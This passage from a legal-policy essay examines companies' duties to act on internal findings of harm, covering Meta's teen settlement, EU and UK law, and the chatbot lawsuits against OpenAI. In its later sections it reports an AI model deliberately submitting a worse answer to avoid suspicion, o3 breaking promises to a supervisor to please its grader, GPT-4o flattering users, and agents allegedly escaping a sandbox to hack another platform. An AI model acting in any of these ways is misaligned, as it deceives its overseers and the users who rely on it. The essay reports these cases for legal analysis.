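Section II.B.5, on the interruptions at 60 and 90 minutes, comes closest to forcing a decision. Meta must give an auditor data on how well the interruptions work, with separate results for teenagers who average at least 60 minutes a day and for those who average at least 90. The separation is sensible because an overall average could hide the results for heavy users. Meta keeps control of the design, but it is presumed to comply only if it has assessed the evidence in writing, considered changes, and either made them or recorded why it did not.

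Under a rule like this, a company can't ignore a finding without recording a decision, with its date and author. But the wording doesn't seem to require a good reason, so Meta could apparently comply by writing "We declined because sessions fell."

An independent auditor is supposed to catch this. MLex calls the role the "key enforcement pillar" of the settlement. For five years, the auditor will check compliance and report to a committee of six attorneys general from both parties, with summaries for the public. The auditor can examine Meta's data, systems and internal records and talk to its staff, but can't see documents covered by legal privilege. That is a serious gap, given how involved Meta's lawyers became in its research after 2021. The gap is smaller for written refusals, because Meta can't rely on a reason it won't show the auditor.

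Outside researchers may also get better access to platform data. Meta says it will set up an independent research foundation and share data from users who consent, Bracy reports in *Meta, US attorneys general reach multibillion dollar settlement*. Users who consent may differ from those who don't, but a foundation with this data could run the large studies that universities can't.

### What the settlement doesn't decide

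Meta denies the allegations and admits nothing. The agreement also provides that it sets no standard of care (a benchmark for what a reasonable company must do) and no precedent in states or countries outside the deal. So a teenager suing Meta in Florida can't rely on the two-hour limit alone to show that anything looser is negligent.

The deal doesn't end claims by injured individuals or pending claims by school districts, so the research it requires could become evidence in those cases. The same risk discourages companies from doing research voluntarily. Meta now has to do the research, but its staff may still be tempted to design studies that are unlikely to find much.

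Evidence on whether the changes work will take time, because Meta has until late December 2026 to introduce the interruptions and the chronological feed, and until late February 2027 to make most other product changes. It has a year to start checking ages more reliably. Even then, the standard for commercial age checks allows Meta to misclassify 10% of 16- and 17-year-olds as adults, and these teenagers would get none of the default protections.

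In *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, Bansal and Hendrix (2026) quote James Steyer of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, who took the settlement as proof that "the prospect of paying real money works". Others they spoke to doubted that the settlement would change much, though the privacy group EPIC called the commitments an improvement.

### Europe requires an assessment before the launch

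The settlement binds one company in part of one country. The EU's Digital Services Act imposes similar duties on every platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 34, these platforms must assess the serious risks that their design and algorithms create, including risks to minors and to users' physical and mental well-being. They must do this every year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks they identify, such as adapting their recommender systems.

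The Act therefore applies directly to the optimizer, which American judges have mostly been unwilling to interfere with. If a platform's assessment records that Policy A harms 8% of users and that the platform has tested a less harmful alternative, the European Commission can ask why the platform still uses Policy A.

The requirement to assess a feature before launch has already had an effect. In April 2024, TikTok launched an app in France and Spain that rewarded people for watching videos, but it had not first assessed the risk of addiction. The Commission opened a case, and TikTok suspended the rewards within days. That August, it made a binding commitment not to bring them back in the EU. The case was easy in one respect, because the rewards were new and TikTok gave up little by dropping them.

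Changing an established feed is harder. In February 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalized recommendations broke the law, and that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night. On July 10 it made preliminary findings about addictive design at Meta, again citing infinite scroll, autoplay and push notifications. Neither finding is final, and the companies can dispute the evidence or offer commitments. A final decision against a company can bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue. For Meta the maximum would be roughly $12 billion, close to the guaranteed part of its settlement with the states.

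The Act also requires an independent auditor to review each large platform every year. A platform that rejects one of the auditor's recommendations must give its reasons in a written report. The platform later publishes the assessment, the audit and its response, but it can first remove confidential information, which is likely to include the most useful numbers.

### Britain ties the duty to the finding

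Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 links research and action more tightly. A service that children are likely to use must assess the risks to them and repeat the assessment before any significant change to its design. The assessment must cover features that affect how much children use the service, and the Act gives autoplay as an example. The company must then take proportionate steps to manage the risks the assessment identified. If it finds a kind of harmful content that the Act doesn't list, it must notify the regulator, Ofcom, and report how common that content is.

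This could tempt a company to identify as few risks as possible, because it has no duty to manage a risk it hasn't identified. The Act counters this by requiring assessments to be "suitable and sufficient", and Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. A company would have trouble defending an assessment that left out a worrying internal study it already had.

A larger gap comes from Ofcom's codes of practice. The law treats a company that takes the measures in a code as meeting the duty the code covers. This gives companies certainty, which small ones probably need. But if a company's own research then finds that the measures aren't working, it has little legal reason to go further until Ofcom updates the code. The duties also focus mainly on harmful content, so they fit the dieting videos better than a teenager who can't stop watching harmless ones.

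### Product safety law starts a clock

American companies that make physical consumer products have a much simpler duty. Under section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act, a company must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission immediately (within 24 hours) once it has information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product defect could create a substantial hazard. If it isn't sure, it generally has ten working days to investigate. It can report without admitting that the product is defective.

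The agency's regulations also deal with the problem of the three teams by treating the company as having the information once it reaches an employee who can reasonably be expected to understand its significance. They normally allow five days for that employee's information to reach the chief executive or the person responsible for reporting, and nobody has to prove that the chief executive read it. If this rule applied to the dieting report, the company's silence would become an offense within weeks.

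For example, Peloton began receiving reports in December 2018 of people and objects being pulled under the back of its Tread+ treadmill. By the time it told the agency in 2021, it had more than 150 such reports, including reports of 13 injuries and a child's death. In 2023 it agreed to pay about $19 million, mostly for the delay.

The rule probably doesn't cover a social media feed, because the Act defines a consumer product as an "article". It would also need some adjustment to work for feeds. A treadmill that drags a child underneath is plainly dangerous, but a survey in which 13% of a group report feeling worse is harder to interpret. If companies had to send every such result to an agency within a day, the agency would receive thousands of weak findings, and companies would have another reason not to run surveys. A longer deadline and a threshold for seriousness would help. The five-day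 rule is the most useful part to copy, because it makes the company responsible for getting findings to somebody who can act.

### What directors have to do

Shareholders can sue a company's directors for failing to supervise it. Most large American companies have been incorporated in Delaware, where the leading case is *Caremark* (1996). Under *Caremark*, directors breach their duty if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious problems to them, or if they have one and consciously ignore its warnings (usually called "red flags"). In 2023 a Delaware judge held that senior officers have a similar duty within their own areas. This could cover the head of a division that runs a ranking system who sees a serious finding and neither acts on it nor reports it to superiors.

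The duty is narrow. Shareholders have to show bad faith, and a poor decision made honestly isn't enough. Delaware courts also distinguish warnings that a company is breaking the law from warnings about ordinary business risk. An 8% harm figure doesn't by itself show that the company is breaking the law, so directors who discussed it and kept Policy A probably wouldn't be liable.

A court or agency order can require a company to act on what it finds. Facebook's shareholders alleged that its directors had let the company violate a 2012 privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission, which led to a $5 billion penalty in 2019. The order made loose handling of users' data a specific legal violation that the directors were supposed to prevent. The shareholders' case went to trial in July 2025, but the two sides reached a deal on the second day, so the judge never had to rule on what the directors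 knew. Meta's *Stipulation and Agreement of Settlement, Compromise, and Release* (2025), dated that November, sets out the terms.

The 2026 consent judgment could do the same for teenagers' safety. If the auditor reports that Meta is failing to measure exposure to harm, and the directors read the report and do nothing, shareholders could point to a red flag about a legal duty and a dated record of who received it. Any damages would normally go to the company, not to an injured teenager, so the possibility of a shareholder lawsuit mainly gives directors a reason to read the auditor's reports.

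### What investors can sue over

Investors can also sue if a company's public statements contradict what it knows. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit let shareholders go ahead with claims that Facebook had described misuse of users' data as something that might happen, when it already had. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal but dismissed it in November 2024 without deciding it. By the same reasoning, a company risks a lawsuit if it tells investors its product "could" be found to harm teenagers when its own researchers have already found that it does.

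Ohio's public employee pension fund sued Facebook in November 2021, after the Wall Street Journal published the company's leaked research. The fund alleged that Facebook had misled investors about the safety of its products, especially for children, and that the share price fell when the truth came out.

These claims can involve billions of dollars, so finance departments take them seriously. But they don't require a company to study its product or fix it, and the simplest way to avoid them is to say less. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that investors can't sue under the main antifraud rule over pure silence, only over statements that are false or that mislead because they leave out facts. A company can therefore find a harm, keep the system running and stay within securities law by saying nothing about safety. The settlement forbids Meta to make misleading statements about its safety features,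 according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), and Meta could likewise partly comply by advertising those features less.

| Rule | Look for harm? | Report it? | Change the system? | Explain a refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's settlement | Yes, for teenagers | To the auditor | Fixed limits, plus steps to reduce exposure | Yes, for the interruptions |
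| Digital Services Act | Yearly and before major launches | To the Commission, and partly in public | Yes, if reasonable and proportionate | Yes, if the auditor recommended a change |
| Online Safety Act | Yes, and before significant changes | New kinds of harmful content | Yes, but following the code is enough | Partly, through records of the measures taken |
| Product safety reporting | No general duty | Within 24 hours | The agency can seek a recall | No |
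| *Caremark* | Directors need a reporting system | Up to the board | Directors must respond in good faith | No, but minutes help |
| Securities law | No | Only to keep other statements from misleading | No | No |

### Does this only produce paperwork?

A company could complete the required paperwork and change nothing. The sociologist Lauren Edelman found something similar in American employment law. Companies responded to discrimination rules by creating policies and offices, and judges came to accept these as evidence of fairness whether or not they worked.

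Facebook's history supports the objection. A 2012 privacy order required the company to get regular outside assessments. In 2017 the accounting firm PwC reported that Facebook's privacy controls had worked effectively over the previous two years. During that time, Facebook had learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had improperly obtained users' data. That episode accounts for $459 million of the 2026 settlement. PwC had checked whether Facebook had a privacy program and followed it, not whether users' data was safe.

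There is also evidence on the other side. From the late 1980s, a number of US states made factories write plans for reducing toxic pollution but generally didn't require them to carry the plans out. In a 2007 paper, the environmental policy researcher Lori Bennear compared about 31,000 plants and found that those covered by such laws cut their toxic releases more than the others did. Having to look for cheap improvements apparently led some managers to make them. Factories also had to publish their releases each year, so anyone could see whether a plan had worked.

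That is probably the most important condition for social media too. A company can write an excellent risk assessment and still set the penalty for harm too low to change what the optimizer picks. An auditor who reads only the assessment will approve it, and would have to compare the share of users harmed this year with last year's to see that nothing has changed.

Written records have some value even when they change nothing at first, because a dated record of a refusal to act makes the next refusal riskier in court. But careful people will start writing with a jury in mind, and the records will become less useful for running the product.

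### A procedure that reaches the score

None of these rules specifies how a company should turn a research finding into a change in its ranking system. A company that wanted to comply in substance could do this in four fairly ordinary steps.

Each serious finding gets a named owner who can change the system's objective, or who reports directly to someone who can. For the dieting report, the owner would be the head of ranking. A well-being researcher is the wrong choice, because the researcher can only ask for a change.

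The owner gets a deadline, perhaps 30 days for a grave risk and 90 for others, to add a term to the score, set a limit, order a better study or refuse. A better study needs its own end date so that the company can't study a harm indefinitely. The deadline has to apply to the version already running, because a launch test won't catch the harm that version is already causing.

The launch gate then has to measure harm well enough to notice it. Suppose 8% of users are harmed and the company wants to catch a rise to 8.5%. By the usual rule of thumb, each group in the trial needs about

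16 × 0.08 × 0.92 ÷ 0.005² ≈ 47,000 users

for an 80% chance of detecting it. A large platform can survey that many people, though not for every small change, so it might pool related launches and test them together. The gate should also have a fixed ceiling as well as a limit on each increase. Otherwise ten launches could each add a quarter of a point and all of them pass.

If the owner adds no constraint, a senior executive signs a written reason that includes the numbers. With a million users, switching from Policy A to Policy B reduces viewing by two million minutes a day and keeps 30,000 people from harm. An executive who refuses to switch is deciding that keeping one person from harm isn't worth losing 67 minutes of other people's viewing a day, or 67 cents if each minute brings in one cent of advertising. The executive may have a good reason, since the 8% could be mostly mild annoyance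 or the survey could be wrong. In that case, the executive should write down that reason and what evidence would change the decision.

Company lawyers will dislike this last step, because the signed page would be one of the first documents a plaintiff asked for, and it would name someone senior enough to support a claim for punitive damages. Few companies are therefore likely to adopt the procedure voluntarily. Regulators could encourage it by treating a prompt and honest record as a reason for a lower penalty, while still requiring the company to fix the harm. Meta's settlement already requires a recorded decision about the interruptions at 60 and 90 minutes. Extending that requirement to the ranking score would need only a small change in wording, but Meta would probably resist it much harder.

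## Does the same reasoning apply to companies that train AI models?

Chatbot developers also train their models to raise a score, although a chatbot has no feed to rank. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company does this for ChatGPT. OpenAI takes a model that has already learned to predict text and trains it on examples of good answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model answers a prompt, OpenAI rates the answer using several "reward signals", and training makes highly rated answers more likely.

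Some reward signals come from people paid to compare answers, and others from users who click thumbs up or thumbs down. Automated graders supply the rest. A grader may be a program that checks whether code runs, or a second model that judges whether an answer is safe. Together they work much like the formula behind a feed:

score of an answer = w₁ × correct + w₂ × helpful + w₃ × safe + w₄ × liked by users + …

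A developer can respond to a finding of harm much as a platform can, by changing the score or adding a launch test. It can also edit the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before every conversation. Editing the prompt takes hours and requires no new round of training, but it leaves the model with the tendencies it learned in training.

A feed uses its formula every time somebody opens the app, so engineers can change a weight in the formula and see a different feed the same day. A chatbot's developer uses the score only during training. Afterward the model keeps whatever habits the score produced, and nobody can easily tell from inspecting the model which signal caused a bad habit.

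### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions, a pattern AI researchers call sycophancy. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Suppose, for example, that the main signal gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.7, while 60% of users would give the honest reply a thumbs-up and 80% would give the flattering one a thumbs-up.

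| Training setup | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Main signal only | **0.80** | 0.70 |
| Add users' clicks with a weight of 0.4 | **1.04** | 1.02 |
| Halve the main signal | **0.40** | 0.35 |
| Make both changes | 0.64 | **0.67** |

An engineer who tested either change alone would see the honest reply score higher. The defect is therefore harder to identify than in the social media cases, where plaintiffs can point to a score that counts minutes. A lawyer could still call the combination of changes defective, or blame the company for not testing it.

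OpenAI's launch tests of the combined model did not cover sycophancy, a risk the company had discussed in GPT-4o "for a while", or emotional reliance, which its researchers were studying. The standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style. OpenAI launched the model because of the positive signals from users.

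By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday, which took about a day.

Information moved better here than among the three teams in the earlier example. OpenAI weighed the testers' doubts when it decided to launch, so a plaintiff wouldn't need to add up what different employees knew. But the doubts were vague. They would support a negligence claim, because a careful company that had been discussing sycophancy would probably have tested for it. They are thin evidence of the conscious disregard that punitive damages require, and the quick withdrawal points the other way. (This is OpenAI's own account, published a week after the launch. Internal messages might make the warnings look stronger or weaker.)

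OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and said it had changed its rules to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the user trials looked good. At Facebook, by contrast, people proposing a safer feed often had to show that it wouldn't hurt engagement. American evidence law would probably keep OpenAI's new rules out of a negligence trial over the April update, because it generally bars using later safety fixes to prove negligence. It gives much less protection to the company's explanation of what went wrong. A plaintiff harmed by a later model could ask whether OpenAI followed the new rules.

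### What the families say OpenAI knew

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. He had started using ChatGPT as a study aid in September 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025, according to the law firm Tyson & Mendes. He died before OpenAI released the update it later withdrew, so the case has to depend on the product's ordinary design.

The Raines are suing for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports their allegation that OpenAI already had technology to block users seeking copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. If so, OpenAI had a possible remedy, much as Instagram did with hidden like counts. But abruptly ending a conversation with a suicidal teenager is less simple than refusing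 to reproduce a song, because it might leave him more alone. A jury would need expert evidence on whether ending the conversation is safer than continuing it.

OpenAI answered in November 2025 that ChatGPT had not caused the death. It said that Adam had told the chatbot about years of earlier suicidal thoughts, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025)). Those responses are useful evidence that the company had safeguards, but they may also help the parents, because they suggest that the software repeatedly detected signs of danger while the conversations continued. Perhaps no employee read the conversations, so the question, as with the dieting videos, is whether the company knew of the danger because its software detected it.

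Seven more lawsuits followed that November. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI knowingly released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative", in the words of Fortune (2025). OpenAI's account of the April update supports part of this claim, because the company admits that staff had discussed the risk. But it doesn't show that anyone warned of so serious a danger, or that any warning came before the original release in May 2024.

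In February 2026 a San Francisco judge combined twelve cases, including the Raines', and paused them until a new judge took over. Matthew Raine had opposed the move, according to the order in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). By December 1 the group had grown to 33 cases under Judge Ethan Schulman (Focal News, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). A federal lawsuit over a murder-suicide is proceeding separately. OpenAI argued that it overlapped too much with a state case, but the judge refused to pause or dismiss it, Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports.

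These plaintiffs have transcripts, a kind of evidence that social media users usually lack. One of the newest cases concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. His father told KQED, in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions with ChatGPT. A jury can read what the chatbot wrote and when, instead of trying to reconstruct a feed. The defense can also use every remark the teenager made in the transcript about other troubles.

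### Is a chatbot a product?

OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would protect the company from strict product liability. The Raines argue that ChatGPT is a defective product, less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026).

Whether a chatbot is a product or a service affects how much its developer's internal research matters. If it is a product, a plaintiff may be able to win a strict liability claim over a defective design without showing what the company knew. If it is a service, the plaintiff has to prove negligence, and an internal memo about sycophancy could decide the case. Either way, a failure-to-warn claim depends on risks the company knew or could have known about.

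The main ruling so far comes from a Florida case. Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI, its two founders and Google in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let almost all of Garcia's claims go ahead. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress failed, because Garcia had not properly alleged outrageous conduct.

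Lawyers differ in how they describe the ruling on whether software is a product. According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), Conway rejected the argument that software can never be a product and allowed the design claim. An article on Mondaq says the question "remained open". Both descriptions are defensible, because a judge who refuses to dismiss a claim decides only that the plaintiff may try to prove it.

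Garcia's lawyers at Tech Justice Law say Conway also found that Garcia had adequately alleged Google's "actual knowledge" of the chatbot's dangers. Character.AI's founders had worked on the underlying technology as Google engineers, and Google later supplied the company with computing infrastructure. The founders also remained defendants because of their personal involvement in the product. In the social media litigation, by contrast, the court dismissed personal claims against Mark Zuckerberg because the plaintiffs had not tied him closely enough to the alleged concealment.

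Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle the case before it reached a jury. The court dismissed it and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the deal or ask to reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). The agreement covered several families. Fortune (2026) reports that the companies did not disclose the terms and that the court filings contain no admission of liability.

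Character.AI announced its bankruptcy that October, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. Families who sue a small developer therefore have good reason to look for a richer defendant. Proof of what an investor or partner knew may help them more than proof of what the developer knew.

### Whose words are they?

Section 230 protects services from liability for information that somebody else provides, but a chatbot writes its own replies. Developers could argue that a model works more like a search engine because it summarizes existing text, as the law firm Houston Harbaugh explains. That argument is reasonable when a chatbot quotes a web page, but much weaker when it writes a personal message to a distressed teenager, because nobody else wrote that message.

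This removes a large obstacle. The teenager who received dieting videos would probably lose in several courts because other people made the videos. If a chatbot had written the dieting advice, she could base her claim on the advice itself, without having to separate the design from the content.

The First Amendment may protect developers better. Character.AI argued that the amendment barred Garcia's lawsuit, but Judge Conway was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that a language model's output is speech. The free-speech group FIRE criticizes her analysis as cursory in its *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. An appeals court could well disagree with Conway, since users have an interest in receiving information even if no human wrote it.

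### Knowing about one dangerous user

A developer can also learn of warning signs about a particular user. In February 2026, a shooter killed and injured people at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Victims' families sued OpenAI for failing to alert the authorities, although the company had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" (Michigan Public, 2026).

In September, further plaintiffs alleged that OpenAI's safety team had recommended referring the account to the authorities, and that officials responsible for public relations, including global affairs chief Chris Lehane, had overruled it. OpenAI disputes this, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). If the plaintiffs can prove it, they will have evidence that a senior person received a specific warning and decided not to act, which most of the social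 media plaintiffs had to search for.

OpenAI's position is stronger when it had no such warning. It has asked a Florida federal court to dismiss a lawsuit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It argues that it could not have known about the shooter's plans and had no legal duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

An automatic flag shouldn't count as knowledge by itself. Suppose one in a million of 500 million users is planning violence, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 450 dangerous people and about 500,000 harmless ones. Reporting them all to the police would seriously harm privacy and overwhelm the police. A human reviewer's conclusion about one account is far better evidence, so the alleged recommendation matters a lot in the Tumbler Ridge cases.

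### Findings the developers publish

Meta's most damaging studies became public through leaks and lawsuits, whereas AI developers publish many of their own worrying results, often in reports that accompany a new model. Anthropic, for example, disclosed that a version of its model Claude Mythos had gained unauthorized access to a test's answers and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

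That example comes from a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) asked whether training teaches a model to please its grader instead of doing what its developers intended. This is hard to detect because both kinds of model behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior.

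The researchers therefore made what the grader rewards conflict with what OpenAI's leaders want. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing a task at any cost, while the leaders prefer honesty. They trained a second copy on documents in which these were reversed. They then gave both copies a coding task that could be completed only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

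| Version of OpenAI's o3 | Broke the promise when the grader favored completion | When the grader favored honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was already breaking the promise at close to the 87% rate before it received any of the documents, so the first set didn't teach it to lie. It mostly stopped lying because it learned that the grader rewarded honesty.

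The researchers tested intermediate versions of o3 without safety training and limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested, so the study is not direct evidence of how ChatGPT treats a lonely teenager. Its legal importance probably lies in what it implies about the tests developers rely on. A model that has learned to produce what graders reward may do well on a safety test and behave differently elsewhere, so a good score is weaker evidence that the developer took care. A company that helped to publish this finding will have trouble claiming it had no reason to doubt its tests.

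A company's published research is good proof that it knew about a risk. Plaintiffs don't have to find out which executive received a slide deck, though they still need to link the published risk to their injury. The research can also count against competitors, because the *Borel* rule would require them to keep up with published science.

A technical paper does almost nothing to warn users. A parent deciding whether a 13-year-old may use a chatbot won't read about "contrastive belief updates", and a court would ask whether the company adequately warned the people at risk. Publishing the paper helps a developer answer the charge that it hid the danger, but it can't make up for a reassuring statement made to a different audience.

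Eight state attorneys general are making roughly that argument in separate lawsuits filed against OpenAI on October 14, 2026. They mainly allege that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states describe sycophancy as a way to increase engagement and build dependency. The states also cite OpenAI's own admissions about an incident involving its AI agents and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

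In November, four nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, asking a California court to block further development of the most advanced AI (Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026)). Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped a protected environment in July and hacked an outside platform, and that the company discovered this only days later. OpenAI could argue that it didn't know about the escape and hack in those first days, but the nonprofits could reply that a developer running hundreds of agents should have been watching them.

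The Federal Trade Commission can compare what developers publish with what they keep private. It has subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations and reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents and safeguards, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The subpoenas do not establish wrongdoing. But a developer that sees its disclosures quoted in lawsuits has a reason to publish less, the same reason Meta had to do less internal research.

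### What the AI laws require

Newer laws require some disclosure, which weakens that incentive. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, makes the largest developers publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, is similar but has a 72-hour reporting deadline. It was due to take effect in January 2027.

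Both laws are aimed at disasters. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A chatbot that harms teenagers one at a time doesn't meet that definition, and neither would the GPT-4o update. The promise-breaking result wouldn't count as an incident either, because the law excludes deception that a developer elicits in a test designed to do so.

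The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models goes further. It is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign it must decide whether a model's systemic risks are acceptable before releasing it, and must reduce the risks or hold the model back if they aren't. They must also report serious incidents, within ten days if the model was involved in a death. That could cover a case like Adam Raine's, but only if the company learned of the death and suspected that its model was involved.

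None of these rules compensates an injured user. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill would treat AI systems as products and create a federal product liability claim against their developers, so families would no longer have to argue about whether ChatGPT is a service. They could sue over a defective design in any state, but a failure-to-warn claim would still depend on what the developer knew or should have known.
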